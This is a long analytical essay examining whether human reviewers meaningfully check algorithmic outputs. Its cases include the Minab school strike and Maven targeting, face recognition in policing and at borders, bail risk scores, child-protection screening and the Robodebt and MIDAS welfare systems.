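On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. Common Dreams gives the death toll as at least 175, while Senator Kelly's office puts it at 168 or more (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). Both say most of the dead were children. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he didn't know enough to assign blame.

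The American military used AI in the campaign, as Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, has said publicly. The main platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and process targets. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the war. Just Security quotes the officer as saying in the declaration that this work helped deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

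The New York Times reported in March that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces hit the school through a targeting mistake. Outdated data had reportedly labelled the building as a military facility. According to later reporting summarised by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If so, someone had noticed that the information needed rechecking.

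Nobody has publicly shown that Maven or any other AI chose the school, and Just Security notes that no one has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Democratic lawmakers asked the defence secretary whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. It is not known what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they had, or whether they could see the date of the last check.

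The investigation should answer these questions, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released its findings by early December. The investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report that the military had put off a related intelligence review. In July lawmakers demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) attributed the quoted phrase to officials involved in the inquiry and reported that officials knew within hours that the American military was responsible. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in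 the story, so these claims need support from another source.

### What a thousand targets a day implies

The pace of the campaign is the main reason to suspect that review was cursory. In the first 24 hours, the military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, which was ten times as many as it could process before Maven.

Because many people worked at once, the 86-second figure does not measure how long each person had to check a target. If 50 teams had split 1,000 targets equally over 24 hours, each team would have had 72 minutes per target, and five teams would have had about seven minutes. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets. If the number was the same as before Maven, a tenfold increase in targets would have cut the time for each to a tenth, unless the software also sped up the checking.

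Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war, when they could have examined each one carefully. But a building's use can change after that check, so someone would have to look again shortly before the strike, when reviewers are busiest.

The military argues that the technology does the searching and leaves the judging to people. Cooper said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, but that humans will always make the final decision on whether and when to shoot. Faster searching could give staff more time to check each target, but only if commanders don't use all the time saved to strike more targets. The reported tenfold increase suggests that they used much of it that way.

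Accuracy figures for Maven are of little help in understanding what happened at Minab. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Those tests are old, and current systems are probably much better. But recognising a tank in an image is a different task from finding out whether a building on a target list is now a school, so a system that is excellent at the first could still pass on an outdated label.

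### Two readings of the failure

One reading of the Minab strike is that people made the kind of mistake they made before AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had located the wrong building. Databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to pass on those doubts, but the strike went ahead. No AI was involved. If commanders at Minab received a warning and bypassed it, they had what they needed to stop the strike, and blaming the software would excuse them.

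On the other reading, the people who approved the target had no independent source to check it against. Suppose the target file, the map and the approval screen all took the label "military facility" from the same old record. Three officers could each compare the file with the screen, find that they matched, and approve. Their agreement would add no evidence that the label was correct, just as Jonas could not find Ana's back pay by comparing her alert with the tax file that caused it. This reading requires only that the process passed the record along faster than anyone updated it, whether or not an AI picked the school.

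There were also fewer staff who might have supplied other evidence. Senator Mark Kelly told Cooper at a hearing that, as he understood it, the command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Part of such a team's job is to know where civilians are. Kelly asked whether Cooper would restore the posts if investigators found an error in the targeting process. One person could hardly have examined a thousand targets in a day, though a larger team might still have missed this one.

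The reported warnings count against the second reading as an account of everyone involved, since somebody evidently had grounds for doubt, but it may still hold for some of them. The person who approved the strike may never have seen the warning, or may have seen only a general note that some data were old, without a list of the targets affected. An analyst can't stop a strike with a warning that others are free to leave unanswered. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities by finding out who received the warnings, whether the warnings named the school, and what an officer had to do to hold back a target. They could also count how many targets reviewers rejected that day and why.

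The two readings lead to different remedies. If commanders ignored a specific warning, the remedy is to hold them responsible and make such warnings binding. If the approvers saw only copies of one old record, the remedy is to give them a recent image, or another source that does not draw on the same database, and the authority to wait for it. Replacing them with more careful people would change little if the new approvers saw the same record.

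The House bill's requirement of a non-AI source might not have been enough at Minab, because an outdated government database would count as one. A recent satellite photograph analysed by AI could have been the better check. The rule would address this failure better if it required the second source to be recent and independent of the first, whether or not AI had processed it.

### Approval and command

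On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to the hearing notice, the five witnesses included experts from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. They said that as AI does more to identify and recommend targets, people have less time to intervene.

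The military's answer is that targeting remains a process of command, as officials had told reporters before the hearing. The Pentagon says responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". Commanders choose the objectives, intelligence staff develop the targets, lawyers advise, and an authorized officer orders the strike. On this view, critics who look only at the final approval miss most of the human control. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to an attack and AI that controls it.

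This answer has some merit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that people can control a system through decisions made well before the last step, and a targeting staff has more places to catch an error than Jonas has at his desk. But the extra steps help only if they bring in separate evidence. If everyone in the chain of command relies on one record, their reviews amount to a single check. Responsibility can also rest with a commander who had no practical way to discover the mistake, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. For Minab, the Pentagon would have to publish what each person in the chain knew, and when, before anyone could say whether its commanders controlled the strike or were only answerable for it.

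## How does human review work in policing and at borders?

The officers who approved the Minab strike were far from the building, but a police officer or border guard who acts on an alert usually meets the person it concerns. The officer can ask for a passport, take fingerprints or listen to an explanation, any of which might expose a mistake by the system. But officers often get this evidence only after stopping someone, and sometimes they prefer the system's answer even when they have it.

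### Candidate lists and match thresholds

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. The match threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. Lowering it produces more alerts, including more false ones, as with Ana's fraud score. When officials search a large database for one face, the software often returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring faces. Unless the software applies a threshold, somebody is always at the top of the list, even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

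The Australian Passport Office uses candidate lists to catch people applying for a passport under a false name. Software compares each new photograph with all existing passport photographs and lists the top candidates, and an officer checks whether the applicant is among them, according to *Improving face identification with specialist teams*.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well passport officers check the matches that face recognition software suggests. The software picked the eight faces most similar to each applicant from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer "not there". Passport officers who did this work every day got 48.1 percent right, and untrained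 people got 47.6 percent. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent and caught no fraud.

The task is hard partly because the software is good at finding lookalikes in a huge database, so the wrong candidates are unusually convincing. Seven specialist examiners did better, at 69.1 percent. They were as likely as the others to say that an applicant on the list wasn't there, but less likely to pick the wrong face. With so few examiners, the experiment can't show whether they did better because of training or natural ability. Among the passport staff, individual scores varied widely, but years of service made no difference.

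Officers probably miss more in their daily work, because people are more likely to overlook targets that rarely appear. White and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Software has improved since 2015, so the right face should appear on the list more often, but that doesn't make an officer better at recognising it.

Meeting the person helps less than one might expect if the officer only looks at the face again. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else.

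### When the software has already given an answer

In newer experiments, people see the software's decision before giving their own judgment. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment of this kind, in which a made-up algorithm gave the right answer on 60 percent of face pairs, the wrong answer on 20 percent and no answer on the rest. People did better when the algorithm was right and worse when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it.

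Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. An earlier verdict of "same" or "different" shifted the ratings by about the same amount whether volunteers thought it came from a person or a computer. A second officer who hears the first officer's conclusion may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the software's.

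Face recognition algorithms influence people more when faces are hard to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face. The experiment on time pressure found that people also relied more on the algorithm when they had to hurry. Officers watching a crowd often have both a poor view and little time.

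Reviewers still have reason to use the software, which is often better at the task than they are. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that the software biased people's judgments but also helped them notice rare impostors. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people improved with the software's help, but the average participant still did worse than the software alone, and only a relatively skilled subgroup did better than it. Most reviewers therefore provide only a weak safeguard when they take a second look at the same two photographs.

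### London's live cameras

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police, or Met, ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six from the control rooms and the street for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

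Of the 42 matches that could be analysed, officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop someone in the other 26 cases. They lost four people in the crowd, which left 22 stops. Identity checks showed that officers had stopped the wrong person 14 times and the right person eight times.

If all 16 matches that officers rejected were false, their review raised the share of correct matches from 19 percent of alerts to 36 percent of stops. But nobody checked the identity of most of the people the officers let pass, so some could have been on the watchlist.

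No one rejected a match until midway through the third observed trial. Briefings told officers that human judgment was critical, but two early ones also described the technology as "100% effective" or "very accurate". Officers also had little time, because they stood next to the cameras and a person would walk past them within seconds of an alert. Control rooms sometimes radioed out a description while they were still deliberating, and officers tried to stop the person every time. Fussey and Murray call this a presumption to intervene.

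A second reviewer didn't always make a stop less likely. During the last trial, officers in the control van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match. The EU's two-person rule instead requires both people to confirm the match before anyone acts.

In that trial, officers on the street also received alerts on handheld devices, including possible matches below the threshold. At least five times they made the decisive choice to stop someone, and they were right twice. In one of the wrong stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the match not credible.

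The Met's current figures are far better. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force made 962 arrests after using facial recognition cameras between September 2024 and September 2025, and recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. The Met says officers review every alert before acting and that none of the false alerts led to an arrest.

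Most of this improvement probably comes from the system and its settings, since officers still stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged. The trials used a threshold of 0.55, while the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the usual threshold as 0.64. Fussey and Murray list the scores for four of their six trials. At 0.64, the software would have flagged only three people in those four trials, all correctly, but would have missed five others it had correctly matched at 0.55. This comparison is rough because newer software may score the same faces differently.

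The Met reports its false alert rate as 0.0003 percent of all faces scanned, but officers review only the alerts. If each arrest began with an alert, at most about 1 percent of alerts were false. This low rate is good for the public, but officers may miss false alerts because they are rare.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on whom the cameras scanned and who was on the watchlists. If half the people at risk of a false alert were Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If a quarter were, it would happen about one time in 2,400. The Met also cites independent tests that found the system balanced across ethnic groups at its current thresholds.

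Comparing faces carefully may not help if two people are closely related. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Fingerprints would have shown the mistake, but he would have had to hand over more personal data to clear himself of a suspicion the software had created.

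Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. The High Court upheld the policy on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The ruling settles whether the policy is lawful, not how often officers catch a false alert.

The Met is expanding its use of live facial recognition. It tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, with staff watching remotely and officers nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests among more than 470,000 passers-by, and plans to expand to the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Results vary by place. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a railway police trial in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no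 direct arrests.

In November 2026, 100 Met officers were also trying out handheld face recognition, according to a Big Brother Watch (2026) statement opposing it. With these devices, the officer who decides whom to scan may also judge the result, so there may be no one in a control room to disagree. The government plans legislation on police face recognition. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed this in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. He had also seen police forces use live cameras in different ways.

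### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Police also use face recognition after a crime, to search a database for a face from a security camera. Investigators don't risk losing the suspect in a crowd, so they have time to make other checks, but they don't always do so. British police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that some acted without making enough further enquiries. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also searched with blurred images or images containing several faces.

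The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, could have cleared most of the people it knew to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a face match. The table lists six cases known from lawsuits and press reports.

| Person arrested | Place and year | Check that police skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Compare his tattooed arms with the bare arms in the video |
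| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Follow up fingerprints and DNA from the scene |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | Ask where he had been, and find a witness who had seen the thief in person |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, 2022, for thefts in Louisiana | Find out whether he had ever been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Ask whether the carjacker was heavily pregnant, as she was |
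| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | Compare his height with that of the suspect, whom the victim described as about eight inches shorter |

In several of these cases, police put the matched person's photograph in a line-up before the arrest, and a witness picked it out. This is much weaker as independent evidence than it seems, because the software has searched a large database for someone who resembles the offender, and a witness may well choose that person even if innocent. In Robert Williams's case, the person who picked out his photograph was a security contractor who had only watched the video.

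Detroit changed its rules in 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need separate evidence that links the person to the crime.

Six cases can't show how often this happens. Someone who never learns that software suggested their name has no reason to complain, and police forces seldom publish how many matches they pursued correctly. The cases are better evidence of how the mistakes occur. Police could have ruled out all six people with information that was already in the file or easy to get.

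### VioGén

Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection she receives. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. This rule makes sense if underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it, but it helps only if officers raise levels that are too low. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's level in about 95 percent of cases.

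In 2024 The New York Times reported that, according to the interior ministry, 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after VioGén assessed them. A judicial review of 98 killings found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Most women in VioGén receive one of these two ratings, so many of the deaths would be in these groups even if the system ranked risks well. The figures also do not show how many attacks police protection prevented, but they do show that a low rating is not a good reason to stop inquiring into a woman's risk.

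The Spanish officer has usually spoken to the woman, and so seems better placed to disagree with the software than an officer looking at a face match. But the answers to the questionnaire come from the same conversation, so if she is too frightened to mention a gun, neither the score nor the officer's own impression will reflect it. A neighbour, a doctor or an earlier police report could provide information she left out.

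The interior ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025. It dropped the lowest risk level, "not appreciable", so a woman who reports violence now starts at low risk or above. This corrects some underestimates without relying on officers to notice them, but it gives officers no more evidence about a particular woman.

### Immigration enforcement

Documents obtained by Privacy International suggest that officials using IPIC, the British Home Office's tool for prioritising immigration cases, must do more work to reject a recommendation than to accept one. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that an official who rejects a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons, while accepting one takes a single click. The Home Office's assurances about the tool had left open whether there was such a difference.

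Besides adding work, this means managers can read why an official rejected a recommendation but not why an official accepted one. If officials accepted bad recommendations without opening the file, managers couldn't tell from the written explanations. The tool also draws on the Home Office's own records, so checking a recommendation against them may help as little as checking Ana's alert against the tax file.

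In the United States, immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a name and immigration details. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the agencies that use the app, has defended it, saying that it is lawful, has a deliberately high match threshold and searches only limited immigration data.

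A high threshold should reduce false matches, but the agent also needs to know what to do when other evidence contradicts a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, said immigration officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, they said an agent could disregard even a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If so, this is the opposite of the EU's passenger-data ruling, which gives the reviewer's finding precedence over the computer's.

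The app makes mistakes. In an Oregon case, an immigration officer testified that it had returned two different names for the same woman, 404 Media reported in January 2026. At least one name was wrong, and the error came to light only because the officer scanned her twice. Illinois and Chicago sued the department the same month over its immigration operations, including its use of face scans.

### Did the reviewer have independent evidence?

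Reviewers in most of these cases could have obtained evidence from outside the system. They differed in when they could get it and whether they had to use it.

| Case | Evidence from outside the system | When it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Passport candidate lists, as tested | None, only the photographs | Never |
| London's live cameras | Identity documents or fingerprints | After the stop, before an arrest |
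| American arrests | Alibis, tattoos, height, fingerprints | Before the arrest, but police did not use it |
| VioGén | Neighbours, doctors, earlier reports | Before the decision, if the officer looked for it |
| IPIC | Information from the person concerned | Before enforcement, if the official asked for it |
| Mobile Fortify | Documents and the person's answers | On the spot, but agents could reportedly disregard it |

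London's identity check is the most dependable of these because police routinely carry it out after an alert and before an arrest. This is why a false alert can lead to a short conversation in London but to days in jail in the United States. The check happens only after police stop someone, so it doesn't prevent stops of innocent people, such as the schoolboy in Romford.

An identity check also tests only whether the software found the right person. In one of the Romford trials, the software correctly matched a man on the watchlist whose case the courts had already dealt with. His documents would have confirmed the match. To learn that the police no longer wanted him, the officers had to check a more recent record than the one that had triggered the alert.

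## How does human review work in courts, welfare and child protection?

A police officer can check a face match against a passport or fingerprints, but a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial can't check a prediction of what that person will do. Welfare officers and child protection workers can use a payslip or a family's records to find that a score rests on false data, though nothing can show in advance whether a child will come to harm. Field studies have found that some reviewers in these offices corrected faulty scores, while others changed almost nothing or made things worse.

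### How a pretrial risk score works

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The judge can set money bail, a sum the defendant must pay to leave jail. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

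A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. The version Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. For example, a man arrested for shoplifting has lived at the same local address for years. He gets 7 points for another open case against him, 2 for a missed court date, 2 for an earlier misdemeanour conviction and 1 because nobody has verified that he can support himself. His total of 12 puts him at moderate risk (6 to 13 points). A history of drug or alcohol abuse would add 2 points and make him high risk. Judges saw only the risk level, so they could not distinguish a score of 14 from a score of 24.

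Judges have a reason to be stricter than the score suggests. As McKay points out, people notice when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

### Kentucky's judges and the new recommendation

In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. These defendants made up 90 percent of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of them without money bail.

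The law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Many defendants pay bail, so the effect on who left jail was smaller. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the tool.

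The economist Alex Albright used the same reform to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels before June 2011, and the new law added advice on how to act on them. In the first version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), the advice increased lenient decisions by about 50 percent for defendants just below the high-risk line. Albright's 2025 version lowered the estimate to 30 to 40 percent, because in about a fifth of cases judges had probably not looked at the risk level before the law required it.

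Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges because the legislature would now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Fear of blame can make reviewers confirm bad alerts, as it might at Ana's agency, but here it may have led judges to jail fewer people. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody observed what the judges were thinking.

In the 2024 analysis, the advice raised the share of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the reform, judges had treated the two groups about equally at low and moderate risk. Afterwards, white defendants at these risk levels were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

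Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and those who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient advice less often. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the reform, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A court that checked only whether each judge treated Black and white defendants alike could have missed most of the problem. Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the advice, differences in risk levels would still have left a gap of 3.3 points.

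### Do judges improve on the algorithm?

Judges who override a score may know something it leaves out, or they may be wrong. It is hard to tell which, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this using 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The court's rota assigned its 62 judges almost at random, so they saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases showed roughly how often such defendants got into trouble. The economists used this to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that no judge would look worse merely for being lenient.

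The judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations, including more than half of those to detain someone. For 90 percent of the judges, the people they released had more missed court dates and new arrests than those the algorithm would have released at the same rate. Nearly 70 percent could have done better by flipping a coin when they overrode the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

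The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had similar years of experience.

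These judges had little opportunity to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The result is strong evidence against this kind of review, but weaker evidence about judges who hear both sides. The measure of misconduct also includes new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

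Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when public attention was greater. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra attention did not make the judges' decisions better.

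### The Wisconsin trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether an algorithmic risk score changed a judge's bail decisions. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, draws on age and nine facts about criminal history, and comes with a recommendation for either cash bail or a signed promise to return to court. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff gave the judge the score only if the case number ended in an even digit. In the early data, which cover 1,891 cases, the judge asked only for a signature about equally often without the score (705 of 943 cases) and with it (705 of 948).

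Although these totals are nearly identical, the score did change some of the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which used a slightly updated version of the data, found that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the score and 25 percent with it. After seeing the recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail more often where the tool recommended it and less often where the tool recommended a signature. These changes roughly cancelled out, and the decisions became no more accurate.

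Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge without the score imposed it in 25 percent.

The Wisconsin analysis and the mid-Atlantic study made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, so they tested how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin analysis tested the recommendations as the county had set them, including how much risk should trigger cash bail. In terms of signal detection theory, a tool can have better sensitivity than a judge and still do harm if its decision threshold is too strict.

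The Wisconsin judge also had more information. Every case came with a police officer's sworn account, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from electronic files without a live hearing. The researchers could see everything those judges saw, which removes one of the main uncertainties in studies of this kind.

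### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone phones the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk of later harm, based on government records about the family. If the score for the risk that the authorities will have to remove the child from home is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" label and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

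After the launch, the county discovered that the model had been receiving wrong data because some database queries returned zero for families that did have a record. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into real child abuse cases, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova to study them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores the screeners were shown.

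The screeners caught many of the cases whose displayed scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those with a higher true score for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families investigated in that range, which suggests the screeners had found real problems.

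Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that should not have had it, so they rejected wrong labels only somewhat more often than labels in general. At lower scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. Ana's fraud alert is also an overestimate, so the Allegheny results are less encouraging for her than for a child whose danger the computer has underestimated.

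The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the score the model would have produced with correct data. It therefore shows that screeners can compensate for faulty data, but not that they can predict harm better than a working model.

The screeners could make up for the fault because the score was only one of their sources. They also had the phone call, in which a teacher or neighbour might describe a bruise or an empty fridge, and the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the model had received a zero. They had time to check the records, and they knew how to read them because they had done the job before the score existed. The screen did not show which data had gone into the score. The researchers thought that showing the data might have helped screeners discover the fault, or might have led them not to check the original records.

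Later research on such tools is mostly favourable to human review. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that if Allegheny had followed the score alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Under the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In a randomised trial elsewhere in the United States, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave teams of social workers a similar score for some reports but not for others. Children whose teams saw a score went on to have fewer hospital visits for injuries. The teams did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills suggest that having it let them concentrate on other details of the report. This is better evidence than Allegheny's accident because the reports that came with a score were chosen at random, but it is only one trial.

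### Poland's three categories

In Poland's employment offices, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories based on their answers from a registration form and an interview. People in the third category, classed as hardest to place, could get very little of the training and other help available. According to official figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, advisers changed the algorithm's category in only 0.58 percent of cases.

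Nobody knows how many categories were wrong, so this figure alone doesn't prove that review failed. It may also miss some disagreement, because an adviser who disliked the likely result could record an ambiguous answer differently instead of overriding the result. But advisers were under pressure not to override the computer, so it is unlikely that they agreed with it because it was right more than 99 percent of the time.

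The Polish advisers had met the people they were classifying, while Allegheny's screeners only heard about the families by phone, but meeting someone was evidently not enough. Most of the computer's data came from the adviser's interview with the job seeker, so an adviser who reread the recorded answers would have the same information the computer had used, unless the job seeker had mentioned something the form had no place for.

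### Two systems that averaged people's wages

Michigan's MIDAS and Australia's Robodebt both made the mistake of averaging a person's income over a long period, as though that person earned the same amount every week.

Suppose an Australian earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June with no other income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Dividing this by 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the claimant appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The averaging produces a false debt even though every figure in the government's files is correct.

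Before Robodebt, an officer who noticed a difference between the two records would investigate it and could ask the employer for payslips. Averaging was supposed to be a last resort. The new scheme dropped this investigation and asked the recipients, some of whom had left the job years earlier, to prove what they had earned each fortnight. If they didn't respond or couldn't find the evidence, the system could calculate a debt from the average. The department went from pursuing about 20,000 discrepancies a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The staff who remained formally responsible for checking notices had far more cases and much less evidence about each one.

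In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not meet the requirements of social security law, and that officials went ahead anyway. A more attentive reviewer could have cancelled individual debts, but the method would still have been unlawful.

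By then the government had already agreed to repay or cancel the debts, which came to about A$1.76 billion and affected some 433,000 people. In November 2023 it accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. One was a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review and rules that independent experts can inspect. The government consulted on one in late 2024. A separate inquiry that year found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

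In Michigan, MIDAS spread the quarterly wages that employers reported evenly across the weeks of the quarter. A person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been working while claiming. The state later audited about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and about 31,000 in which a person had taken part, and 44 percent of the second group were wrong. One likely reason is that staff started from the same averaged wages as the computer, so Michigan's promise to put a person in every case would help only if that person also had weekly wage figures.

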